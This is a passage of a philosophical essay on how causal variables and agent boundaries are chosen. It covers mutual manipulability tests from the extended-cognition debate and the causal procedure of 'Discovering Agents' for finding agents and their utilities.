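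Spirtes considers a stronger version of this argument. The particles are in different places, so an instantaneous change to C alone would require a faster-than-light signal between them. Barring some strange quantum coupling, nothing could produce such a change reliably. He accepts that this might make the positions the right variables for the particles, but he doesn't think the argument covers most of causal inference. A prediction about a manipulation still applies if the manipulation happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could produce it reliably. Also, many variables don't have separate locations, such as GDP and inflation, which are both features of the whole economy.

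Physics doesn't always favour separate positions either. A steady wind that pushes two identical particles equally moves their midpoint without changing the distance between them. If someone can only turn the wind up or down and stretch the pair symmetrically, the midpoint and the distance are the variables they can change one at a time. Woodward's reply still works here, since physics explains this too. But the explanation depends on which forces are available, and none of the tests for good variables can determine that.

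### Starting from elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, make the available actions the starting point. The usual definition is circular, they argue, because an action is an intervention on X if it affects other variables only through X, and we need a causal model to know that. They therefore begin with a set of actions that count as elementary. X causes Y if the set contains only two types of action:

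- actions that change X and preserve the relation between X and Y
- actions that preserve X and change the relation between X and Y

Suppose a child releases a ball on a sloping track and a sensor measures its speed at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher, which changes the starting position but not how speed depends on it. Moving the sensor changes how the measured speed depends on the starting position, but not the position itself. The position is therefore the cause. To change the typical speed without changing how we would estimate the position from it, we would have to change both the child and the sensor, adjusting one to suit the other.

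*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, applies the definition to an urn of red and blue balls. We can swap a ball for one of the other colour, and we can add or remove red balls. With 5 blue and 10 red balls, a swap might give 6 blue and 9 red, which changes the number of blue balls but keeps the relation red = 15 − blue. Adding a red ball instead gives 5 blue and 11 red, which keeps the number of blue balls but changes the relation to red = 16 − blue. So the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If we could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue ones.

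Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this sounds strange, but something similar can happen with more realistic variables. Suppose advertising determines sales in one town, and sales determine the advertising budget in another. Someone who acts only in the first town will find that average advertising affects average sales, and someone who acts only in the second will find the reverse. Both are right, because the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available.

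Which variable is the cause can also depend on circumstances. Their example is the total amount of food a group of rabbits eats and the amount each rabbit eats. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetiser raises both, so the amount per rabbit is the cause. If food is scarce, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, while providing more food raises both, so the total is the cause.

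### Moving the line between actor and system

This account may depend on where we draw the line between the system and whoever acts on it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that moving the line by leaving variables out of the model does no harm, as long as no omitted variable is a common cause of two that remain. An action that changes only one mechanism in the original model then changes at most one in the smaller model.

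Suppose a dial controls a boiler and the boiler heats a room. Directly adjusting the boiler changes only the mechanism that sets its output. If we leave the boiler out of our variables and treat it as part of the actor's equipment, the same action still changes only one mechanism, the one that sets the room's temperature. But if the boiler heats two rooms, leaving it out makes one action change two mechanisms. The condition excludes this case because the boiler is a common cause of both temperatures.

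The theorem shows that a choice of elementary actions can be consistent when we enlarge or shrink the system, but it doesn't select the actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave outside their framework why some actions are more elementary than others. They suggest that physics may help, since quantum computing researchers already study which operations are simple given the interactions in nature. This brings their account close to Woodward's reply.

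### What has to come from outside

So the tests alone don't single out one set of variables. We also have to either limit the rewritings we allow or specify a set of basic manipulations. Limiting the rewritings keeps causal abstraction from becoming trivial, but even a strict limit can leave many candidates, as in the particle example.

A set of basic manipulations can narrow the choice of variables much further. Suppose we choose setting P1 to any value and setting P2 to any value as the basic manipulations. If we put each variable in its own block, the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues allows only rewritings that relabel the values of a single variable, such as changing inches to centimetres, or that reorder the variables. The variables are then fixed in every way that matters for causal analysis.

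These criteria may pick out different variables for people who have different basic manipulations. Spirtes points out that one drug might change LDL, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL the same. A doctor with one drug for LDL and another for HDL has a reason to describe patients by those two variables. A second doctor, with one drug that changes only the total and another that changes only the difference, has an equally good reason to use the total and the difference, even though both doctors treat the same bodies.

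## Where do the criteria draw the line around a person using a tool?

Two doctors with different drugs can have good reasons to describe the same patient by different variables. But even when everyone agrees on the variables, the tests can disagree about where an agent ends. Take a person who pushes an object with a stick. The brain sends a command, either "push" (1) or "don't push" (0). The hand then moves or stays still, and so do the stick and the object. The hand and the stick each copy the previous link in the chain with 1% error, and the object copies the stick with 20% error. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

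Suppose we choose the command's value at random, with equal probability. The stick fails to match the command when exactly one of the first two links fails, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%. By the same reasoning, the object fails to match the command about 21.2% of the time. The command's information about the stick or the object is 1 bit minus the uncertainty left by the corresponding error rate.

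| Link | Mismatch with the command | Bits while the person holds the stick | Bits when the stick is on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Stick | 1.98% | 0.86 | 0 |
| Object | 21.2% | 0.25 | 0 |

If we draw the edge where fine-grained manipulability drops sharply, it falls at the tip of the stick. The figure can never rise along a chain like this, because each link gets the command only through the one before it, so we need a rule for how large a drop marks an edge. The choice is easy here, since the figure drops by 0.06 bits from hand to stick and by about 0.6 from stick to object. But if the person glued the object to the stick, so that it copied the stick with 1% error, the object's figure would be 0.81 bits and no drop would stand out.

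### Two edges for one stick

When the person puts the stick down, the command still moves the hand but no longer affects the stick. If we want a boundary that stays the same across the person's ordinary situations, stability is a reason to draw it at the hand.

Both answers are valid because they serve different purposes. A bystander who wants to avoid being prodded needs to know how far the person's commands reach now, which is to the tip of the stick. A physiotherapist who wants to know what the person will be able to control tomorrow, with or without a stick, needs to draw the boundary at the hand, though the two would agree about the result of every intervention.

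Whether the stick's relation to the hand counts as stable also depends on what the model leaves out. A genotype's unstable effect on a trait became stable once the model included temperature, and adding a variable for grip does something similar here. Let G be 1 if the hand is gripping the stick and 0 if it isn't. The rule "the stick copies the hand if G = 1, and otherwise stays where it is" holds in both situations. With G in the model, instability is no longer a reason to exclude the stick from the agent, and the agent's boundary moves whenever G changes.

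We also have to decide which situations count. A local anaesthetic could cut the hand's figure to 0, so if we counted anaesthesia as an ordinary situation, the boundary would move up the arm. A blind person who hardly ever puts down a cane has more reason to include it within the boundary than someone who picks up a stick once a year. Both tests also start from the brain's command, so they assume that the command is inside the agent and help only to decide how far out the agent extends.

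The physicist Niels Bohr also used the example of a person using a stick. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite it to show that the boundary can plausibly include or exclude the stick, depending on the activity. They treat the boundary as part of a frame, the set of modelling choices relative to which a system counts as an agent, and call such choices arbitrary. That seems too strong for the stick, because although we choose the purpose, which boundary serves it depends on how well the command controls each link.

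### Boundaries as weak links

Another approach looks at how strongly neighbouring things interact. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that many complex systems are made of parts that interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with one another. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between cubicles, the cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. The thick walls are therefore the natural boundaries. The philosopher John Haugeland applied this idea to the mind in the 1990s, arguing that brain, body and surroundings exchange so much information, so quickly, that there is often no clear boundary between them.

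In the stick example, the weak link is between the stick and the object. Taken alone, the links from command to hand and from hand to stick each carry 0.92 bits, while the link from stick to object carries 0.28, so the edge is again at the tip. But the weak-link and fine-grained-control criteria don't have to agree. In a chain of 20 links, each with 1% error, every link carries 0.92 bits and no link is weak, yet the command provides only 0.35 bits of information about the state at the end of the chain.

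Weak links can also occur inside an agent. The optic nerve, for example, has about a million fibres to carry signals from more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells in the eye. If we put a boundary at every narrow channel, the eyes might end up outside the person.

Kaplan's *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (2012) concluded that no existing criterion was completely successful and proposed deciding by experiment instead.

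### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan's proposal belongs to a debate about extended cognition, the idea that some thinking takes place partly outside the brain. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended it in 1998 with the example of a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that something can be causally connected to a thought without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands because of the motion of air molecules, but the molecules aren't part of the strip's expansion.

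To separate parts from mere causes, Kaplan borrowed a test that the philosopher Carl Craver had developed for neuroscience in 2007. Under this test, called mutual manipulability, something counts as a working part of an activity if three conditions hold:

1. It is located within the activity in space and time.
2. Intervening on it changes the activity.
3. Intervening on the activity changes it.

For example, suppose damaging a mouse's hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) makes the mouse worse at navigating a maze, and having it run the maze changes the activity in its hippocampus. The hippocampus is then part of the mechanism for navigating. Gravity isn't, because changing gravity would affect the mouse's running, but nothing the mouse does will change gravity.

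Kaplan's main example is a 1995 experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen as quickly and accurately as they could. They usually looked at the pattern once before picking up a block and again before placing it, apparently to check the colour first and the position second. One look per block would have been enough if they had memorised both together. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, copying took about three times as long, although the pattern was still easy to see. Giving people the task changes their eye movements, and restricting their eye movements changes how they do the task. Kaplan concluded that the eye movements are part of the remembering.

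The stick passes the same two-way test. If we ask the person to push the object, the stick moves, and if we hold the stick still, the pushing fails. But the object passes too, since it moves when we ask the person to push, and nailing it to the floor changes the pushing. Only the condition about location could exclude the object, and to apply it we would already need to know whether the object lies within the activity, which is what we wanted to find out.

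Krickel (2020) points out in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that this condition can't simply be dropped. Being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. She adds that including the condition doesn't beg the question, because many things located within an activity aren't working parts of it. For instance, a mouse's stomach digests while the mouse runs the maze. This is a fair reply about the eye movements, which clearly happen during the copying, but it helps less with tools, because people may disagree about whether the activity extends to where the tool is.

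### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

A deeper objection, which Michael Baumgartner first developed with Alexander Gebharter, is that nobody can carry out the third step as Craver described it. An ideal intervention on one variable can't affect another except through the first. But anything that changes a whole activity also changes at least one of its parts, and not through the whole, because wholes don't cause their own parts. Similarly, nobody can change the total of two dice without changing a die, and the total doesn't make the dice land as they do.

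Baumgartner and Wilutzky (2017), in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, apply this to Kaplan's argument. If we require ideal interventions, nothing passes the test, so not even brain activity counts as part of thinking. They conclude that the requirement is too strict. Woodward had by then loosened his definition, so that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts. But then we have to know what the parts are before we can tell whether an experiment counts as an intervention. Fixing the gaze is an intervention on both the eye movements and the copying for someone who thinks the first is part of the second, but an ordinary intervention on a cause for someone who thinks cognition stays in the brain. The data fit both views.

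Baumgartner and Wilutzky also argue that any result consistent with the eye movements being part of the copying is consistent with the same outside causes always changing both. Experiments can therefore show that something is not part of an activity, by changing the two independently, but they can never show that it is, so the choice between the accounts has to rest on other grounds. The part–whole account explains why every attempt to separate the eye movements from the copying fails, and predicts that future attempts will fail too. The common-cause account is simpler because it doesn't need an extra kind of dependence.

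When many attempts to separate two things have failed, a part–whole relation seems to explain the failures better than unspecified common causes do. But few opponents of extended cognition believe that common causes explain the eye movements. They believe that the eyes and the brain affect each other, and explaining failed separations doesn't settle whether that interaction is one process or two.

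Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, rejects the sharp division between causes and parts. He argues that when two things continuously affect each other, each can be both a cause and a part of the same process. The eye movements would then qualify as parts, but the critics would ask which causes are close enough to count.

### Testing what lies between an input and an output

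Craver later revised the test with two colleagues. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, describe an activity as a process that starts with an input and ends with an output. An experimenter then never has to intervene on the whole, only on its input or on a step along the way. Applied to the stick, with the command as input and the object's movement as output, their requirements are:

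1. If we give the command but hold the stick still, the object doesn't move, or moves differently.
2. If we move the stick ourselves, the object moves.
3. If we give the command and don't interfere, the stick moves as the object does.
4. The stick's movements in these experiments are of the same kind and cover overlapping ranges.

The last requirement prevents a mistake that Craver and colleagues illustrate with a worm. Brushing its head with a hair makes a certain neuron fire faster, and making that neuron fire extremely fast can kill the cell. But brushing never makes it fire that fast, so we can't combine the two results into one process that runs from brushing to cell death.

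On this account, a working part is anything that lies causally between the input and the output, as anything that meets all four requirements does. The stick meets them easily. But if we choose the hand's movement as the output, the stick is no longer between the endpoints, and if the object strikes a bell and we choose the ringing as the output, the object becomes a part as well. The test finds what connects two endpoints, but we have to choose them. Craver and colleagues accept something close to this, saying that a mechanism is always a mechanism for doing something and that its boundaries often differ from those of a body or a cell. So the test can show that the stick is part of pushing this object, but not that it is part of the person.

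Craver and colleagues acknowledge that the revised test also misses some parts. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle in place is essential to the drive, but nobody can move the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. Removing one kidney may not change the balance of water and salt in the blood, because the other kidney makes up for it. They therefore claim that passing the test is enough to establish that something is a part, but not that every part must pass it.

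*Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022), which Kaplan co-wrote, uses the revised test to defend his conclusion about the block-copying experiment. It also discusses fish, which may swim faster by using the swirls of water they create. Some studies recorded the swirls that different species leave in their wake. Another exposed fish to artificial swirls and found that they held their position with less muscle activity. Gillett and colleagues present these as the two halves of the test, but the fish made the swirls only in the first half. To meet the fourth requirement, someone would have to show that the fish's own swirls fall in the range that makes a difference. The case is suggestive, but weaker than the one for eye movements, where both experiments involve the same movements.

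### What the revised test can't exclude

The latest criticism comes from Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025). They argue that because failing the revised test proves nothing, the test can never show that a tool is not part of someone's thinking, and so it favours extended cognition from the start. The criticism matters because other researchers have adopted the test. One has argued, for example, that a wearable holographic display and its holograms are part of the process by which a person predicts a protein's structure.

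Baumgartner and Casini also argue that something can pass the test without being on any working route from input to output. In a simplified version of their example, the person pushes the object with a foot as well. In the morning, the stick follows the hand but is too far away to touch the object. In the afternoon, it touches the object, but a motor moves it whatever the hand does.

- In the morning, we give the command, and both the stick and the object move.
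- In the afternoon, we give the command and hold the stick still, and the object moves less far than usual.
- In the afternoon, we push the stick ourselves, and the object moves.

The stick passes the test, but the command never reaches the object through it. We could catch the mistake by blocking the foot, keeping the other conditions the same throughout, and checking whether the command still moves the object. It wouldn't move the object in the morning or in the afternoon. Baumgartner and Casini note that a test of this kind can both include and exclude steps along a route. So if being a part just means being a step on a working route, we can repair the revised test using ordinary causal methods. Baumgartner and Casini see this as a loss, because Craver originally aimed to describe a relation between parts and wholes that is different from causation.

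Baumgartner and Casini's own theory defines parts by the impossibility of separating them from the whole. A set of things located within an activity makes up that activity if everything that changes the activity also changes something in the set, no member of the set is redundant, and this remains true however many more causes are examined. On this theory, both kidneys are parts and the bicycle bracket isn't. Nobody can examine every cause, so the conclusion that something is a part is always provisional. Baumgartner and Casini say the same of the conclusion that something isn't a part, whereas Baumgartner and Wilutzky held that experiments could conclusively rule a part out. Like Craver's original test, the theory takes for granted which things are located within the activity, so it can't settle a disagreement about whether pushing takes place partly in the stick.

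Biempica (2026) proposes a mutual manipulability test for a person working with an AI system. Changing the system's memory, context or training should alter the person's reasoning, and changing the person's goals or prompts should alter the system's output. Two people in conversation would probably pass this test too, so the proposal relies mostly on its second requirement, a high degree of integration on eight dimensions, to tell the cases apart. The question is then how much integration is enough, as it was for the number of bits in the stick example.

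### Arms, eyes and gestures

Even if these tests find genuine parts of an activity, they may find too many. Krickel points out that arm movements pass the tests in the block-copying experiment. Changing the pattern changes how people move their arms, and holding their arms still stops them from copying. Yet nobody thinks this shows that memory extends into the arms. The same reasoning would make legs part of finding one's way to a museum.

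Requiring fine-grained control doesn't solve this problem, although it does rule out background conditions such as the heartbeat. Stopping someone's heart ends any mental task, but nobody can adjust the heartbeat to change one answer in a word puzzle and leave the rest alone. In a block-copying task, however, the arm does have fine-grained control, because nudging it just before the person puts down a block changes where that block goes.

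Krickel solves this by varying the task. The experimenters were interested in short-term memory, and copying blocks by hand is only one way to study it. If people say aloud where each block should go and a computer places it, they don't need their arms, so arm movements are part of the manual version of the task and not of short-term memory. Anything that is part of the cognitive capacity has to appear in every version. This requirement tests for stability across different ways of exercising the same ability.

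One version without a part is enough to exclude that part, but including it would require checking every version. Gillett and colleagues think eye movements plausibly pass. Krickel leaves the question open because blindfolded people might be able to copy a pattern by touch, and she knows of no study that has tested this. Her caution seems right, since the original experiment doesn't show whether people could copy the pattern without their eyes.

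Her best candidate for a part outside the brain is gesturing while solving spatial problems. People gesture on the phone and in the dark, gesture more when a problem gets harder, and do worse when an experimenter forbids it. Researchers have found such gestures in several kinds of spatial task, but her condition requires them in all kinds.

For the person with the stick, the result depends on how broadly we define the ability. If the ability is moving things that are out of reach, the person could use a broom or throw a ball instead, so the criteria exclude the stick. They also exclude the hand if the person can kick the ball. If the ability is pushing things with a stick, the person always needs a stick, so the criteria include it. Krickel accepts that the answer depends on the ability. On her account, gesturing may be part of solving spatial problems but not of social communication, even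 when the same person makes the same movements.

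## Can a causal test find the agents in a system?

The tests in the stick example started from the brain's command, which meant assuming that there was an agent and that the command belonged to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find agents without knowing in advance where they are or what they want. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

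A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and they were motivated by AI safety, where researchers try to work out what a system has an incentive to influence and can get this wrong if they misidentify the agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its own definition of agency on this definition of an agent, with conditions on generating actions, modelling their outcomes and adapting.

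### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
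- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse goes right. If we change the 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. This shows that its choice is a decision, since a mouse acting out of habit would still go right. Changing the ice has a similar effect. If the mouse went where it intended only 25% of the time, it would do better to aim left to end up on the right.

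We learn nothing from some changes. If we reduce the 0.9 only to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side, both choices succeed half the time wherever the cheese is. So we have to try large enough changes under a range of conditions.

The mouse also has to find out about the change, so we have to keep the change in place over many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the right changes its position in that trial, but gives it no reason to choose differently.

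### Mechanised causal models

In an ordinary causal model, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. A mechanised causal model adds a variable for the mechanism behind each of these three variables. The mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects one trial, while an intervention on a mechanism affects every trial, so the mouse can adapt to it.

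Arrows can run between mechanisms, and in this example they run from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing. This reverses the order of events in a trial, because the mouse chooses before it gets any cheese, but its rule depends on where the cheese is likely to be.

The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does under any settings, draw an arrow.
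2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, check whether the response continues when W no longer affects anything else, and whether it stops when V no longer affects anything else. If both are true, the arrow is *terminal*.
3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

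The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal. Getting the cheese doesn't affect anything else in the model, so the response passes the check on W. If we put the mouse on the right square whichever way it chooses, its choice makes no difference and it stops responding to where the cheese is, so the response also passes the check on V.

If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it stands, it has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule isn't terminal. The mouse's position is only a means of getting the cheese. The procedure labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility.

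### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which the decisions affect the utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent does what is best for it in every situation, given what the others do.
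3. If several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, according to a fixed order.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The fourth assumption, that only agents adapt to the consequences of their actions, is close to the definition of an agent. The theorem shows that experiments can find agents if this assumption is true, but it doesn't prove the assumption.

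Without the third assumption, we could explain the mouse's switch as a whim, because any behaviour is optimal for something that values all outcomes equally. The assumption implies that a mouse that didn't care about outcomes would never switch.

No real mouse meets the second assumption. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision, although it may mislabel other variables as decisions. Under these conditions, the model must include something that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and the experimenters must be able to change the agent's best choice in a way the agent can learn about.

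The number of experiments is a practical obstacle. In the comments on *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), his summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That seems right for the number of pairs, but in the worst case we have to test each pair under every setting of the other variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 90 ordered pairs, each with 256 settings of the other eight, which makes about 23,000 combinations. Twenty variables have about 100 million. Tom Everitt, another member of the team, replies that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant, because the main value of the work is clarifying concepts.

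### Who does the adapting?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After training, the program's policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore the agent, and the trained policy generally isn't. A system that kept learning could be an agent itself.

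Ryan Carey, who has co-written work on the incentives of AI systems, objects in the comments that the definition leaves unclear what counts as a policy. He asks whether a spinal reflex is one, and whether a fighting ant is acting on a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers, and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt answers that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat inherits it from its designers. He contrasts these cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The distinction seems useful, but it shows that the definition alone doesn't determine where the agent is. We also have to decide how much time the system has to adapt and what may change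 in the meantime. The mouse adapts within a few trials, but the thermostat adapts only if we also allow its designers to change it.

Another reader of the *Discovering Agents* post objects to the division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. The reader argues that a mechanism may exist only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and we know of it only through the variable it governs. The reader also points out that people can change their policy after a single event, while the division assumes that policies stay fixed during each trial.

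Everitt says that repeated situations provide a natural division. Suppose a gambler chooses between slot machines in round after round, and the payouts in one round affect her choice in the next. If we leave out the individual payouts and merge the rounds, we are left with an arrow from how the machines pay to how she chooses. This works well for the mouse and the gambler but is less help with a person who faces a situation once and thinks it through.

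### Agents and independent mechanisms

The stability methods assume independent mechanisms, but this procedure finds an agent exactly where one mechanism responds to another. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the independence principle fails for agents' decision rules and for the mechanisms those rules respond to. Methods that rely on the principle should therefore be used with care on data that involve agents, such as social data or data from AI systems during training.

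The rule behind the mouse's choice changes whenever the cheese moves to the other side, which is the evidence that there is an agent. A researcher who selected variables only for their stability might reject the mouse's choice because of that same change.

The conflict is less severe if we include the mechanisms as variables, because this makes the relation stable, much as including the grip did for the hand and the stick. The rule "go right" is unstable, but "go whichever way is more likely to lead to the cheese" holds wherever the cheese is and however slippery the ice. So an agent's goal can be stable while its behaviour isn't. But to find such a relation, we need to have seen the agent in several environments.

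Not every dependence between mechanisms indicates a decision. One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a recommender system that chooses what to show people. Some researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if designers build the click predictor from past data, people's reactions to recommended content affect its predictions, which affect what the system recommends. The system therefore still adapts to how it influences people. The predictor's mechanism responds to people's reactions even though the predictor isn't making a decision.

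The ordinary diagram of this system is the same whether or not the predictor depends on such data. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that we can trust an incentive analysis based on the diagram only if decision rules are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

### One agent or two?

Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts. A critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose that action 1 brings a reward 80% of the time and action 2 brings one 30% of the time. The critic learns to predict 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor chooses action 1.

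If we swap the two chances, the critic's predictions swap and the actor switches to action 2. But if we swap the chances while holding the critic's predictions fixed, the actor stays with action 1. So the actor responds to the world only through the critic's predictions. The procedure finds two agents with different utilities. The actor's utility is the reward predicted for its action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction.

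Kenton and colleagues also describe the system with a coarser model that includes only the action, the resulting state of the world and the reward. In this model, the action responds directly to changes in the world, so there is one agent and its utility is the reward. The coarse model also implies, as most people would expect, that the system has an incentive to influence the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that a seemingly reasonable diagram, in which the critic was the only agent, implied the opposite.

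Kenton and colleagues called the coarse model accurate without proving it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove this for a version with two actions in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by extending causal abstraction to models with mechanisms. The coarse and detailed models predict the same action when we change how actions lead to states or how states lead to rewards.

However, the coarse model cannot represent an intervention on the critic. Suppose someone tampers with the critic so that it always predicts 0.3 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2. The actor will then choose action 2 even if action 1 brings more reward, and we need the detailed model to see why. "One agent" and "two agents" are therefore both correct, but they support different interventions.

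Two agents with the same goal are harder to tell apart. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that share a utility, although only the human knows exactly what it is. The procedure merges them into one agent because the same utility connects all their decisions. This violates the theorem's first assumption, and Kenton and colleagues treat the result as a mistake they hope to correct.

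Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that suggests when such a merger would be right. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, each gets 2. If both choose 0, each gets 1. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

- If each agent does what is best given the other's current choice, they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 twice, so the one-agent model is wrong.
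- If each agent expects the other to adjust to its choice, both choose 1, and the one-agent model is exact.

Whether we can treat a human and a robot as one agent depends on how they respond to each other, which we can test.

The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a worker's effort affects only the firm's profit, while the boss sets the worker's pay in response to how hard the worker generally tries. The worker has a reason to try harder, but only because doing so would affect the boss's policy. The theorem's assumptions exclude this kind of strategy, and Kenton and colleagues show that in a similar case the procedure wrongly classifies the decision as an ordinary variable.

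### When groups count as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether countries behave like single agents. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and used a model with one agent per country to predict the new levels of pollution. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its original level, or at its average level when the voting method was random.

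| How each country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Maximise citizens' total utility, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 95% lower |
| Median vote | 89% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9% higher |

The last result isn't good evidence that the country lacks agency. On any one occasion, the country does exactly what the chosen citizen wants, so it acts like a single agent, although nobody can predict which citizen will be chosen.

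They also prove that some variables in a coarse model can't be "non-trivial" agents, meaning agents whose behaviour responds to changes elsewhere. This holds for a variable if the mechanisms that make it up don't respond to any others and the model's summary of its direct causes loses no information. The result could help show that a group of AI systems hasn't formed a collective agent, although AI systems that learn from one another won't meet the first condition.

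Total cholesterol shows why the condition on information matters. The same total can contain more or less LDL, so in a model that uses only the total, the mechanism for heart disease seems to respond to people's diets, even though the body works the same way.

Jørgensen and colleagues' definition could even count heart disease as a non-trivial agent, because it allows a utility that is the same for every outcome, which makes any response optimal. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this because the mechanism would respond in the same way if heart disease had no effects, so the arrow isn't terminal.

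### Four kinds of frame-dependence

If the labels and the number of agents change with the variables, perhaps there is no fact about where the agents are. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on a frame. They divide an account of agency by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues into four requirements, and argue that each depends on a prior choice.

- **A boundary.** An agent has to be distinct from its surroundings, but there are often several plausible places to draw the line. If a program uses a neural network to process what it observes, we could put the whole network inside the agent or only its last few layers.
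- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its wings itself, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To make this distinction in a causal model, we first have to choose the variables. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues.
- **A goal.** We can describe any system as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. We need a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
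- **Adapting to pursue the goal.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if we count any change in output, and not adaptive if we count only changes in the rule.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention the possibility of preferring frames that are useful for prediction or explanation.

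Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour or internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that approaches like Kenton and colleagues' may give different answers depending on the level of agency the observer assumes, and don't explain how a system starts an action. They would look instead for a mechanism inside the system by which it sets its own goals. This doesn't settle where an agent's boundary lies, since they take the distinction between system and environment for granted.

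The argument about adapting seems the easiest to settle, because "adapting" can mean two things. A thermostat's output responds to the temperature, but its rule doesn't change when someone rewires the heater. The mechanised model represents these two kinds of response separately, and once we say which one we mean, no disagreement remains.

The argument about goals is strong if we can only watch a system, but weaker if we can intervene. Moving the cheese distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to go right. But it doesn't rule out every strange goal, and we still need an assumption, such as fixed tie-breaking, to exclude a mouse that doesn't care about anything.

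### Is the answer arbitrary?

An answer that depends on the choice of variables isn't arbitrary if there are reasons to prefer one choice. Speed also depends on the frame of reference, but people who use different frames can convert each other's measurements. We can examine how far something similar holds for agents by applying the procedure to the mouse with different sets of variables.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
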